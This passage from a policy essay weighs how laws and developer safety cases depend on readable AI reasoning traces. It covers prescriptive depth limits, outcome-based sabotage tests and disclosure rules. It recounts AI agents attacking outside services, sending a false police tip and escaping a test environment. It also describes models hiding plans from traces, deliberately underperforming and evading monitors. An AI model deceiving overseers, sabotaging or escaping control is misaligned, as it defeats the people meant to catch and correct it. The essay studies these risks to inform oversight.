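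New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or learning enough to form a reasonable belief that it has. This makes it harder for a developer to wait for proof, so a deleted log and a few other suspicious actions might be enough to start the 72 hours.

The RAISE Act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. The office could probably require developers to report the results of monitorability tests without a new statute. SB 53 provides for an annual review by California's Department of Technology, but the review concerns the definitions that decide which models and developers the law covers.

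Losing readable traces would not change which developers current AI rules cover. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that these rules set their thresholds by the computation used to train a model and place no corresponding obligations on the computation used to run it.

### The federal proposals

Congress had three main proposals for frontier AI in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three and mentions no requirement concerning reasoning traces in any of them, although a short comparison can't rule out one in their full text.

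The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The version introduced in July would have required risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, an original cosponsor, has since revised the bill. An auditor would notice missing traces, but to notice uninformative ones they would have to test the monitor as well as check that the developer had used it.

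The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If readable traces disappeared, licensing could still work well, since the regulator could refuse approval until the developer produced other evidence. It would be more dangerous if the traces remained but silently became unreliable, because the developer could submit a complete and reassuring file and receive official approval.

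The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. The evaluators wouldn't have to rely on the developer's account, but they would still need a way to tell whether a trace omitted something important. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". The officials who defined those levels would decide whether the duty depended on traces.

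The same draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This provision probably depends on traces less than any other in the three bills, because a victim can usually show the damage without knowing how the model reasoned. Traces might still help show which agent caused the damage.

Hashim and colleagues consider timing the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Mowshowitz expects trace monitoring to last less than 18 months without active work on it if OpenAI is right that traces become less informative simply because models improve.

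### The effects on each rule

The entries for the federal proposals reflect their general design, since regulators would still have to settle what evidence to accept.

| Rule | What it requires | If traces disappear | If traces fail silently |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Measure 3.5 | Outside evaluators get the models and any available traces | Evaluators keep only the models | Evaluators can test the traces but don't have to |
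| EU Code, Measure 5.1 and Appendix 3.3 | Appropriate mitigations, with tests of how well they work | Developer must find and test other mitigations | Developer may count a weak mitigation until a test exposes it |
| EU Code, Measure 7.2 | A safety justification and the conditions that would end it | A justification that relied on traces lapses | The justification stands unless a condition refers to a suitable test |
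| EU Code, Measure 7.5 | Information on changes in risk, such as less legible traces | Developer must report the change | Developer can easily miss traces that are legible but incomplete |
| EU Code, Measures 1.3 and 7.6 | Reviews on grounds for doubt and at fixed intervals | Developer has clear grounds for a review | Only the fixed reviews are likely to help |
| SB 53 | A public framework that the developer follows, and incident reports | Developer must revise any promise to monitor traces | Developer keeps its promise but may not discover incidents |
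| RAISE Act | Much the same, with a shorter deadline and rulemaking powers | The same, but the state could ask for other evidence | The same, unless the state requires tests of monitoring |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification, without binding federal safety standards | Verifiers see the gap | Verifiers miss the fault unless they test for it |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Regulator can demand other evidence | Regulator may approve a model on poor evidence |
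| SAFE AI Act | Safety standards and government evaluators inside companies | Evaluators can turn to other tests | Evaluators need a method for detecting omissions |

### Safety arguments that rest on traces

The rules mostly let developers choose their own safeguards, so the frameworks and risk reports that developers write probably depend most on traces. OpenAI is the clearest example, since it calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases. It has signed the EU Code in full and, according to Constantin, has put the computing overhead of monitoring its own systems at 20%. Other companies may rely on traces less.

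Developers use traces most directly to argue that a monitor would catch serious misconduct. OpenAI's sabotage test on Astra supports that argument for a monitor that reads both traces and actions. Without traces, the developer would have to make the same argument from actions alone. It might be strong enough if the agent tried to delete a database, but it would be much weaker if the agent slipped a subtle flaw into a long program.

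Developers also argue that a model rarely attempts misconduct. They may support this by running the model on thousands of tasks and counting how often a monitor flags something. This argument would be visibly weaker without traces, but incomplete traces could lower the count and make it look stronger.

An argument that a model is incapable of causing some harm can also depend on traces, though less obviously. It relies on the model's failure in capability tests, and evaluators can use traces to check whether the model failed deliberately. The European Commission's chapter requires developers to minimise this risk in their evaluations. Astra could fail deliberately without detection when told to, so a trace with no sign of deliberate failure is limited evidence that a low score is genuine.

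Finally, a developer may argue that if something goes wrong, it can find the cause and correct it. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied heavily on traces to do this. Measure 9.2 of the EU Code requires a root cause analysis of a serious incident, including any failure of the safeguards. If developers don't yet have some of the information, they must say so in the report. A developer without useful traces could therefore file an honest report that left the cause unexplained.

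These arguments look like separate layers of protection, and a safety case may combine them as if their errors were unrelated. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer estimates from past traces that an agent attempts sabotage in one task out of 1,000 and that its monitor catches 90% of attempts. The developer would then expect undetected sabotage in one task out of 10,000. If the traces had been leaving out plans, that one fault could make both estimates wrong. The agent might actually attempt sabotage in one task out of 100, and the monitor might catch only half of the attempts. Undetected sabotage would then occur in one task out of 200, 50 times the expected rate.

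Some arguments don't depend on readable traces. For example, a developer can refuse an agent access to certain systems, or check directly whether the software it wrote works. To find out how much a case depends on traces, a reviewer could remove every claim that relies on them and see whether the conclusion still follows.

### Duties that begin with a discovery

Hardly any of the duties in these rules would lapse if readable traces vanished. Neither the EU Code nor the two state laws require developers to produce traces, and only the EU's access clause would clearly lose part of its content. The main effect would be that developers would have less evidence to show they had met their duties.

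Some duties, however, begin only when a developer notices something. The EU Code requires a review when there are reasonable grounds for doubt, SB 53 requires a report after a discovery, and the RAISE Act requires one after a determination or a reasonable belief. If the developer would have noticed the problem through traces, losing them also keeps the duty from taking effect. The developer's safeguards can then get worse without it breaking any rule. Frameworks that promise trace monitoring are fragile in both ways, because they name the technique and the developer also relies on it as evidence of safety.

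The EU's scheduled reviews and mitigation tests avoid much of this problem because developers must carry them out whether or not anyone suspects a fault. But the Code lets developers choose how to test a trace monitor and does not specify what result would be too poor to rely on. There is also no settled view of how ready this kind of monitoring is. Ansari rated the readiness of twenty ways to govern AI models while they run, and a second rater, who scored a sample of seven, disagreed on two. One was chain-of-thought monitorability, which the second rater considered less ready than Ansari did.

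## The case for prescribing readable reasoning

Current AI rules allow a developer to give up readable traces if it can justify its model's safety in some other way. A prescriptive rule could remove that option. It could restrict architecture by forbidding developers to train large general-purpose models that do extensive reasoning in their internal numbers. It could also restrict training by forbidding them to reward or penalise a model for what it writes in its trace. Companies could adopt the same restrictions voluntarily, for example through an architecture-based commitment, which is a promise not to build certain designs.

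The main alternative is to test finished models. For example, a rule could let a company use a model internally only if the model fails to get sabotage past the company's monitors. Supporters of architecture rules don't reject such tests, and some want both, but they argue that tests alone come too late and check for too little.

### Deciding before the model exists

Suppose a company spends a year and a billion dollars on a model with a new architecture, and a test then shows that monitors miss a third of its sabotage attempts. Its developers want to release it, and they can find reasonable grounds to doubt the test. Perhaps the testers trained the model so hard to evade monitors that they taught it a skill it would never otherwise have had. Perhaps the simulated tasks differ too much from the company's real ones. These doubts are hard to dismiss because nobody has settled how to run such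 tests. Fully fixing the problem would mean returning to the old architecture and training again, which is enormously expensive. The company is more likely to do a little extra training that improves the score, and then have the same argument over the next model.

A rule about architecture moves the argument to the planning stage, when changing course is much easier. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) similarly argues that a company can more easily stop work on an architecture that is too hard to monitor if it does so early.

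One reply is that a company will more readily drop a design once it has clear evidence of harm, whereas a ban requires it to give up something valuable based on a prediction. But the evidence may come late. A new architecture may improve a model's silent reasoning only slightly at first, but make that ability grow faster from one generation to the next. Suppose two designs can both handle four-minute tasks without written reasoning. The length of task they can handle grows by half each generation with the old design and doubles with the new one. After one generation, the lengths are six and eight minutes, a gap that a noisy test could easily miss. After four generations, they are about 20 and 64 minutes, and the company may already have built its software and research plans around the new design.

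Tests also cover only misbehaviour that somebody thought to test for. For example, OpenAI caught Astra leaving out influences that its researchers had planted. Someone reading ordinary traces can notice things that nobody planted, as the Hugging Face investigators did when they worked out the agents' goal. A company could therefore keep scoring well on its monitorability tests and still lose much of what people can now learn from traces.

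### Why developers may give up traces anyway

Without a law, developers might not keep reasoning traces, even though the traces are useful. Delaney, Guest and Araujo explain why in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Models that don't reason in human language may perform about as well at lower cost. Everyone might be better off if all developers kept monitorable designs, but each developer could still switch for fear that its competitors would outdo it.

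The monitorability tax is what a developer gives up to keep its models monitorable. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* uses the term more narrowly, for the extra computing power needed to run a smaller model that reasons at length instead of a larger one that reasons briefly. OpenAI found that the smaller model can match the larger one and is easier to monitor.

A two-firm example with invented numbers shows the problem. Firms A and B each make a profit of 10 if both keep readable traces. A firm that switches to latent reasoning saves the tax of 2. If only one firm switches, it also takes 3 from its rival. But each switch makes serious accidents more likely, which costs each firm 3 because customers and governments tend to blame the whole industry.

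| | B keeps readable traces | B switches |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps readable traces | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 12 |
| A switches | A earns 12, B earns 4 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

A earns more by switching whatever B does. It earns 12 instead of 10 if B holds back, and 6 instead of 4 if B switches. B faces the same choice, so both switch and earn 6 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had held back. The firms therefore have a good reason to make an agreement, provided that each can check on the other.

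Now suppose that switching saves 8 instead of 2. Two firms that switch together earn 12 each, so neither wants an agreement. Whether the government should step in depends on what the switch costs everyone else. If each switch costs the public 6, two switches earn the firms 4 more in total but cost the public 12, so a ban is worth having. If switching saved 20, the firms would gain 28 in total, which is more than the public's loss of 12, and a ban would do more harm than good.

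Nobody knows how large the real tax is. Delaney and colleagues argue that its size, compared with the benefit to society, determines whether voluntary agreements would be enough or whether domestic law or an international agreement is needed. A large tax also makes a temporary ban risky. If the ban held for a few years and then collapsed, developers could apply much more computing power to the newly permitted designs all at once, and capabilities might jump.

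Some of the public's loss is hard to quantify. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI. They open with the incidents of 2026. Besides the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI agents attacked the software service RubyGems, Anthropic agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a testing environment and hacked several companies.

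Holding someone responsible for a false tip that an AI agent sent to the police usually requires knowing why the agent sent it. A user may have asked for it, or the agent may have thought the police department was part of a simulation. The record of the agent's actions could look the same in both cases, but its reasoning trace might show which one happened. A law can make the developer pay in either case, but payment alone doesn't show anyone what to fix.

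### A measure that works before training

A law also has to define the designs it forbids. A ban on all latent reasoning would cover every language model, because they all do some of their reasoning in internal numbers. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much latent reasoning a design allows. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent calculations that a model can carry out without passing through something people can read.

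A calculation adds to depth only if it has to wait for the result of another. To add eight numbers, a computer can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last pair, which takes three rounds. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up, so a million numbers take only 20. A model can therefore do a lot of arithmetic in one pass through its layers with only modest depth. The count of depth starts again when the model writes a word and reads it back.

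Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximation for an ordinary Transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers the model carries for each token, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. For a model with 60 layers, 8,192 numbers per token and a text of 131,072 tokens, the two logarithms are 13 and 17, so the depth is about 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. Doubling the length of the text adds only 60. A looped model, which runs through its layers twice before each word, doubles the depth to 10,320. But if the model feeds its internal state back into its first layer for 1,000 steps of latent reasoning, the depth is over five million.

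A legal limit could make use of this gap. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that every open model that reasons in text has a depth of 17,000 or less. If past trends continue, they expect ordinary scaling to raise depth by about 22% a year, doubling it every three to four years. A limit set at several times today's level would allow years of ordinary progress and still rule out long latent reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues propose only that companies track and report depth, so a legal limit would go further.

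A regulator could apply the limit before training, since the calculation needs only the architecture, the training plan and the intended use. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have published a calculator that runs in seconds. Its results for Google's Gemma 3 models were about 28% higher than those from careful hand calculations, which can take several hours.

Both methods produce an upper bound on the depth of a model's computation, because finding the shallowest version is generally too hard. A developer can prove that it complies by presenting one valid calculation below the limit. An inspector would find it much harder to prove that no such calculation exists, so the law should put the burden of proof on the developer.

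The law should not set a fixed limit on depth, though, because the figure depends on how it is calculated. Gemma 3 1B has a depth of 4,490 in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' calculation by hand, 5,728 in their calculator, and 1,954 under Sheffield and colleagues' rules, which allow more work in each step. For secret architectures, Sheffield and colleagues suggest reporting depth as a multiple of a publicly known model's, with both calculated the same way, and a legal limit could take the same form. Redwood Research thinks outside evaluators could verify such figures without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims.

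All these figures depend on which text counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this largely to judgement. Sheffield and colleagues set a stricter standard based on where the text comes from. The model must have learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, it must keep to the vocabulary it learned there, and the developer must not have altered the model to treat the words as code for some other kind of data. Under this standard, each step of reasoning in newly invented symbols adds to a model's depth, but its depth doesn't change if its English becomes garbled during training.

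### Silent reasoning within the limit

A regulator can apply the standard before training because it ignores garbling. But ignoring garbling also exposes the main weakness of an architecture rule, which is that traces can get worse while the architecture stays the same. For instance, a developer can train a model to do in a single pass through its layers what used to take several written steps, without changing its depth. OpenAI's finding about perplexity suggests that ordinary pretraining improvements also increase what models can do without a trace.

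Astra is a difficult case for supporters of a depth limit. Pachocki said its depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so a limit of three times GPT-4's depth would have allowed it, even though its reasoning traces are harder to monitor.

Sheffield and colleagues reply that architecture may still have contributed. OpenAI's previous models may have been no deeper than GPT-4, or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep. Even doubling the depth would equal years of ordinary scaling. OpenAI is quite confident that architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its traces, but such control is only one of the things that affect monitorability. A tighter limit might have caught Astra, but it would have left less room for ordinary progress.

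A better reply is that the limit preserves a model's need to write out some of its reasoning. An AI system planning to set up an unauthorised copy of itself, for example, probably needs a long chain of dependent thoughts. A shallow model has to put some of that chain into text, even if it gets better at leaving things out, whereas a model that can run thousands of latent steps may not have to write any of it. Sheffield and colleagues also suspect that garbled or misleading traces will be easier to fix while depth stays low, though this is only a forecast. The limit does little about harmful acts that need hardly any reasoning, but it would prevent the largest and fastest loss of monitorability, and direct tests could be used to look for slower losses.

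### Designs that the definition misjudges

The definition already works poorly for some current models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, scores unusually high because each of its 61 layers runs two small balancing routines. Each routine adds about 100 to the depth, for a total of about 12,200. Yet each handles only 16 numbers and contains nothing the model has learned, so it can't be hiding any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in their measure.

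Diffusion models cause a more fundamental disagreement. They draft a whole passage at once and revise it repeatedly. Engels and colleagues calculated the depth of one such model from Google in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026). If its intermediate states count as readable, it has 1.1 times the depth of a comparable ordinary model. If they don't, its depth is many times greater, because it can take up to 48 revision steps, though it normally takes 12 to 16. Under a legal limit on depth, whether Google was allowed to build the model could depend on whether experts considered those states readable.

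Depth can also understate hidden communication. Redwood Research warns that agents could communicate out of sight by sharing parts of their internal memory, which would increase depth only slightly.

Supporters can answer that most of these errors are small next to the thousandfold increases that the rule is meant to stop. A developer like DeepSeek could ask for an exemption by disclosing how little computation its routines use. But hidden communication between agents needs a separate restriction, and nobody can predict which designs will matter in five years. The regulator would need the power to revise the measure without a new statute. Pollution rules have had the same problem when the instruments written into them became outdated.

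### Penalties for bad-looking traces

If legislators also required traces to stay legible, a developer facing a fine for strange-looking traces could avoid it most easily by training the model to write tidy ones. The rule would then have caused a failure that the inspector would not notice, because the file would look neat.

Sheffield and colleagues considered a legibility requirement and left it out, partly because training traces to look like clean English could make them less faithful, or hide that they were becoming less faithful. They hold this view only weakly, since a little training pressure might stop a model drifting away from English without doing much damage. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak cites research by Bowen Baker of OpenAI suggesting that using a trace monitor to reward a model during training compromises monitorability. The monitor gives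 a good score when it detects no misconduct, so a model can earn that score either by behaving well or by leaving its misconduct out of the trace. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that, other things being equal, developers prefer not to train traces to "look nice".

The law could avoid this incentive by forbidding developers to show the trace to whatever grades the model during training, instead of regulating how traces look. Developers can break such a rule by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error that exposed traces in this way went unnoticed for a long time and affected Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, among other models. An earlier error had affected a smaller part of Opus 4.6's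 training.

Developers would therefore have to keep records of what each grader could read and also test for damage. *Monitoring Monitorability* gives some evidence that such tests can work. The researchers deliberately put reward pressure on traces, and their evaluations detected the loss of monitorability. But these were simple attempts, and milder or accidental pressure might be harder to detect.

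A complete ban on grading traces would forbid useful repairs such as Bakker and Anwar's, which reward a trace for being informative. An exemption could allow such repairs if the developer showed, with tests not used in the training, that monitors caught more misconduct afterwards. The ban would also not remove the indirect pressure on traces that comes from training a model's answers. A complete ban is therefore harder to defend than the limit on architecture. A developer can calculate a model's depth from its design, but it has to audit its own software to know that no grader ever read the traces.

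## The case for requiring a result by any method

A limit on architecture could have allowed GPT-6 Astra despite its less informative traces. An outcome-based rule would set a standard for whether overseers would notice a model doing serious harm, which is what they ultimately care about.

### Hubinger's proposal

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, proposed a rule of this kind in 2026. A developer could use a model inside the company only if, under serious testing, the model could not carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it. The monitor could use any technique the developer uses in practice, so it might read traces, watch actions, examine internal activations or do all three.

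In the tests, an agent must do an ordinary job and secretly complete a harmful side task while a monitor about as capable as the agent looks for suspicious behavior. Testers push the agent to do its best at both tasks because they want to know whether it could commit sabotage without being caught. A model can therefore fail the tests even if it would never choose to sabotage anything.

Hubinger thinks the trickiest part is probably deciding how much pressure the test should apply. With too little, the developer underestimates the agent, and too much may teach the agent new ways to evade monitors. Hubinger suggests applying as much pressure to evade monitors as the developer's own training could realistically put on the model. A developer that let its graders see traces would then have to apply more pressure than one that hid traces from them.

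The proposal comes from Hubinger's view of why traces matter. He thinks developers' risk reports depend above all on the argument that current models can't carry out sophisticated sabotage without getting caught, and that this argument depends heavily on traces. He considers latent reasoning and training on traces bad almost entirely because they could undermine that argument. If so, a rule may as well test the argument itself.

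### Why the threshold moves

Whether a model passes depends on the monitor as well as the model. Suppose a regulator lets agents get past the monitor in at most 2% of attempts, and this year's model does so in 1%. Next year's model is more capable, writes shorter traces, and gets past the same monitor in 8% of attempts, so the developer can't use it yet. The developer could undo whatever made the traces less informative, or add a probe of the model's activations that lowers the rate to 1.5%. The limit stays at 2%, but developers can use more capable models as monitoring improves. A fixed cap on capability would eventually stop every developer, so it is much harder to get developers to agree to a cap.

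A required result also applies whatever causes monitoring to decline. If ordinary pretraining made traces less informative, a limit on depth would miss the change, but the developer would still have to improve its monitoring to achieve the required result.

People who disagree about traces could both accept a rule that requires a result by any method. Someone who thinks traces are indispensable should expect any developer that damages them to fail the test. Others think latent reasoning will be harmless because interpretability, the study of what models compute internally, will make it readable, and some even think grading traces could encourage models to write out more of their reasoning. They should expect to pass, and the rule gives them a way to prove their point.

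The Frontier Model Forum takes a similar position on architecture. Other things being equal, it recommends designs that need written traces for long reasoning, but only "until interpretability methods can provide similar levels of insight". Korbak, a leading supporter of trace monitoring, argued in the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* that developing measures of monitorability and using them in training and deployment decisions seems to have no significant downside. Defenders of architecture rules still object that such tests come too late and cover too little, though some would accept Hubinger's rule alongside their own.

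The rule's effect would depend a lot on which monitor counts as the one used "in practice". Astra might pass with the sensitive monitor that OpenAI built for its sabotage test but fail with the company's working system, which sometimes didn't alert the security team. The working system is what matters, because it would have to stop a real attempt.

The monitor also has to be running. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the July attack on Hugging Face, in which the company says its current trace monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That monitoring wasn't running at the time. The agents were taking part in an evaluation, and OpenAI said it did not intend the main model for production, so a rule that applied only from deployment might not have covered them. A regulator adopting Hubinger's idea would need to define "use"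 broadly enough to include research and testing, and require the developer to run the monitor it had tested.

### The general argument for outcome-based rules

Governments have long set outcomes without specifying methods. The Code of Hammurabi, one of the earliest known sets of public laws, required a house builder to make the walls solid. A 1993 US executive order directed federal agencies to specify performance objectives in new regulations wherever feasible.

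*Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003) sets out the usual argument, which begins with cost. Suppose two factories must each halve their sulphur dioxide emissions. A scrubber would cost either of them $1 million a year, but one is next to a railway and could switch to cleaner coal for $300,000. Requiring scrubbers would cost the two factories $2 million in total, while requiring only the reduction would cost them $1.3 million for the same cut in emissions. AI developers differ in similar ways. A company whose agents only edit code in a sealed environment might need only to check the code and restrict access, while one whose agents browse the web for days may need every kind of monitor available.

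Outcome-based rules also reward invention. If the law requires a scrubber, a factory owner gains little from a better device. Likewise, a developer that only has to keep its traces readable has no legal reason to pay for research into alternatives, which still need it. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as long tasks by agents in complex environments.

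For now, this also makes the freedom to choose a method partly theoretical. If traces fail before anything else is ready, developers may have no way to pass, and the rule would in effect stop them from using more capable models. Supporters can reasonably say that it should, since nobody could tell what those models were doing. But developers would press hard for an easier test.

The third advantage matters most when a monitoring technique may not last. Coglianese and Nash observe that outcome-based rules can accommodate new technology and hazards in ways that prescriptive rules generally can't. If a law required developers to catch a certain share of sabotage attempts, legislators wouldn't have to amend it when traces disappeared. Developers would have to find another way to meet the requirement.

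Requiring a result also makes the government decide how much safety it wants. It can write a prescriptive rule without making that decision, because it can require equipment without checking how well the equipment works. For example, the rule "Keep reasoning traces readable" doesn't specify how much misconduct an overseer must be able to catch.

There is surprisingly little evidence for this. Coglianese and Nash reported that several participants at a workshop of regulators and researchers thought outcome-based rules were probably better in the vast majority of situations. Yet a search for systematic studies comparing them with other kinds of rule found none. Fourteen years later, in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) still described the reasons for using outcome-based rules as largely theoretical.

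### What can go wrong

Coglianese's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) describes four problems with outcome-based rules. Firms and campaigners still fight over them in court, as they have over the US Environmental Protection Agency's emission limits. Firms can cheat, as Volkswagen did on vehicle emissions. They can also legally do well on the test in ways that do little for its purpose. The fourth problem is tunnel vision, where a rule sets one goal and firms sacrifice others to reach it.

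American rules for medicine bottles are an example of tunnel vision. Regulators at first required only that the bottles be hard for children to open. Adults struggled to open them too, and many left them open afterwards, which increased the risk of poisoning. Regulators took years to also require that adults could open them. A rule that limited only the share of sabotage a monitor misses could go wrong in a similar way. A developer could comply by using a monitor that flagged half of everything, and its staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms, so the rule would also need to limit false alarms.

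The original air bag test used crash dummies the size of an average man, and air bags that passed it turned out to endanger children and smaller adults. Similarly, a monitor tested only on coding tasks might do badly when agents negotiate with each other or handle money.

Regulators can't measure the risk of a rare disaster the way they measure a chimney's emissions, so they have to predict how well a firm will prevent one. Coglianese and Nash report one participant's worry that this leads to "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm sincerely interprets its models and data in the way that makes its plans look safe. A sabotage test is also a prediction, because it uses simulated tasks to estimate what a monitor would catch in real ones. Coglianese and Nash suggest that a prescriptive rule may be better when the risk is high and existing technology is known to work well. The risk from AI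 is high, but given what has happened to traces, it is hard to say that the existing technology is known to work well.

### Harm that has occurred

A rule about results still has to specify which result. It could make developers liable for the harm their models cause. Liability needs no monitoring technique, and it covers kinds of misconduct that nobody thought to test for. It works reasonably well for harms that are common enough to be counted.

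Requiring a result by any method works badly for rare disasters. Suppose a well-run industry has a 0.5% chance of a disaster each year and a badly run one has a 5% chance. The chance of getting through ten years without a disaster is 95% for the well-run industry (0.995¹⁰) and 60% for the badly run one (0.95¹⁰). A regulator who initially thought an industry was equally likely to be well or badly run would, after ten years without a disaster, be only about 61% confident that it was well run.

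The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) warns that a long period without a major accident can mislead regulators. Weeks before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers, President Obama said that new technology had made offshore drilling significantly safer. The Board also points out that firms may underestimate their liability because they don't expect an accident, or because bankruptcy limits what they would have to pay.

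Even common harm can take years to appear. New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with an outcome-based code in January 1993, partly to encourage cheaper and more innovative construction. Builders then put up many Mediterranean-style houses with no eaves and often no drainage gap behind the cladding, so rain got in and rotted the timber frames. May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, dates the first symptoms to the mid-1990s, but the problem became a national crisis only in 2002. According to Layton, in *Regulating the Building Industry*, the consensus estimate was 42,000 failed homes (with a range of 22,000 to 89,000) and a repair bill of NZ$11.3 billion. Layton cautions that this isn't the net cost of the new code, since some houses would have leaked anyway and the code had benefits. May notes that houses in Vancouver leaked under more prescriptive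 rules, but the authorities there halted the use of the cladding until they had updated the code. In New Zealand, local inspectors couldn't judge the new methods, and the problem grew until the damage was obvious.

### Misbehaviour detected in tests

To act before harm occurs, a regulator could set a limit on how often a monitor may catch a model misbehaving in tests. One confirmed case proves that the model sometimes behaves that way, but a low count is much harder to interpret.

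Suppose a developer runs two models on 10,000 tasks each. The old model attempts something harmful 20 times and the monitor catches 90% of the attempts, so it raises 18 flags and misses two. The new model makes 40 attempts, but its traces are less informative and the monitor catches only 25%, so it raises ten flags and misses 30. A rule that limited the number of flags would favour the new model, although it makes twice as many harmful attempts and 15 times as many go undetected.

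There may also be too few tests. If a model would do something disastrous once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has only about a 1% chance of including it. Running more tasks would raise that chance, but it wouldn't help if the monitor can't recognise the disaster when it happens.

### A measured miss rate

The miss rate is the share of harmful attempts that a monitor fails to catch. Testers measure it by instructing an agent to misbehave, so they know how many attempts there were. Hubinger's proposal requires this kind of result, which is the only one of the three that can expose a silent failure before anyone gets hurt. If traces stop being informative, the miss rate goes up.

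The number of attempts matters a great deal. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested Anthropic's process for auditing models before release. They trained three models to sabotage the company without hiding it. A human working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and did not flag two harmless models. That's an encouraging result, but if the process missed as many as 63% of such models, it would still have about a 5% chance of catching three out of three (0.37³). In general, after n independent attempts with no misses, the highest miss rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence is:

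highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is 63% for three attempts, 1% for 300, and 0.01% for 30,000. These figures hold only if the attempts are independent. Three hundred small variations on one task provide much less evidence than 300 different tasks.

A regulator who knows that a monitor misses 1% of sabotage attempts still can't tell how much sabotage it will miss. Suppose a company's agents carry out ten million tasks a year. The monitor will miss about one attempt a year if the agents attempt sabotage in one task out of 100,000, and about 100 if they attempt it in one out of 1,000. Nobody knows the real rate of attempts, because a developer trying to count them has to rely on the same monitor.

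An average miss rate can also hide a serious gap. A monitor might catch 99 kinds of sabotage every time and never catch the hundredth. If the test included equal numbers of each, the average miss rate would be 1%, but an agent that knew about the gap could use it every time. Regulators should look at the worst result for any kind of sabotage as well as the average, and testers should give the agent a real chance to find the gaps.

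The limit on missed misbehaviour can't be zero. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that trace monitoring, like every other known method of oversight, lets some misbehaviour go unnoticed. A developer could therefore meet a limit of zero only by running too few tests to find a miss. METR suggests using measurements of monitors to decide how much and what kind of monitoring a powerful agent needs. The acceptable miss rate would then depend on what the agent can do. A rate of 1% might be fine for an agent that drafts advertisements but far too high for one that maintains the company's security software.

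## The case for requiring developers to justify and disclose

Someone has to decide what miss rate is acceptable for each agent, and the developer already has most of the information needed. It knows which systems the agent can reach, how the agent was trained, and which monitors are running. A process-based rule leaves the decision to the developer and requires it to argue that its oversight is adequate, name the evidence, and tell the regulator when that evidence weakens.

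Coglianese and Lazer found the strongest theoretical case for such rules where the regulator knows neither the right technique nor how to measure the result. AI monitoring is close to that situation. Requiring readable traces wouldn't ensure that they are informative, since Astra's traces are readable but less informative than its predecessor's. A cap on the miss rate would need an agreed test, and researchers haven't settled how hard testers should push an agent to evade the monitor. Singer and colleagues, in *Trust but Verify*, describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early could entrench ineffective policies and acting too late could leave society exposed to serious risks. They present California's SB 53 as a way to ease this dilemma, because the disclosures it requires can inform later laws. SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

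A process-based rule can also outlast the technique a developer starts with. If traces disappear, the developer's old argument no longer holds, and the developer has to find a new one or stop using the model. Legislators don't have to amend the rule, provided they gave the regulator the power to reject a bad argument.

### The two premises of a trace-based safety case

Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, distinguishes four kinds of safety case. A developer can argue that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe (inability), that safeguards would stop it from causing one (control), or that it could cause one but wouldn't (trustworthiness). The developer can also rely on the judgement of another AI system that people have reason to trust (deference). Developers have mostly relied on inability, which becomes harder to argue as models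 improve. Reasoning traces can support a control case if a monitor reads them while the model works, or a trustworthiness case if testers search them for bad tendencies before release.

The simplest argument would be that a monitor read the traces and found no harmful plans, so the model had none. Schulz rejects it because a model's answer can depend on considerations that never appear in its trace. The alternative has two premises. For the danger that a model copies itself out of its developer's servers, they would be:

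1. The model can't do this without written reasoning.
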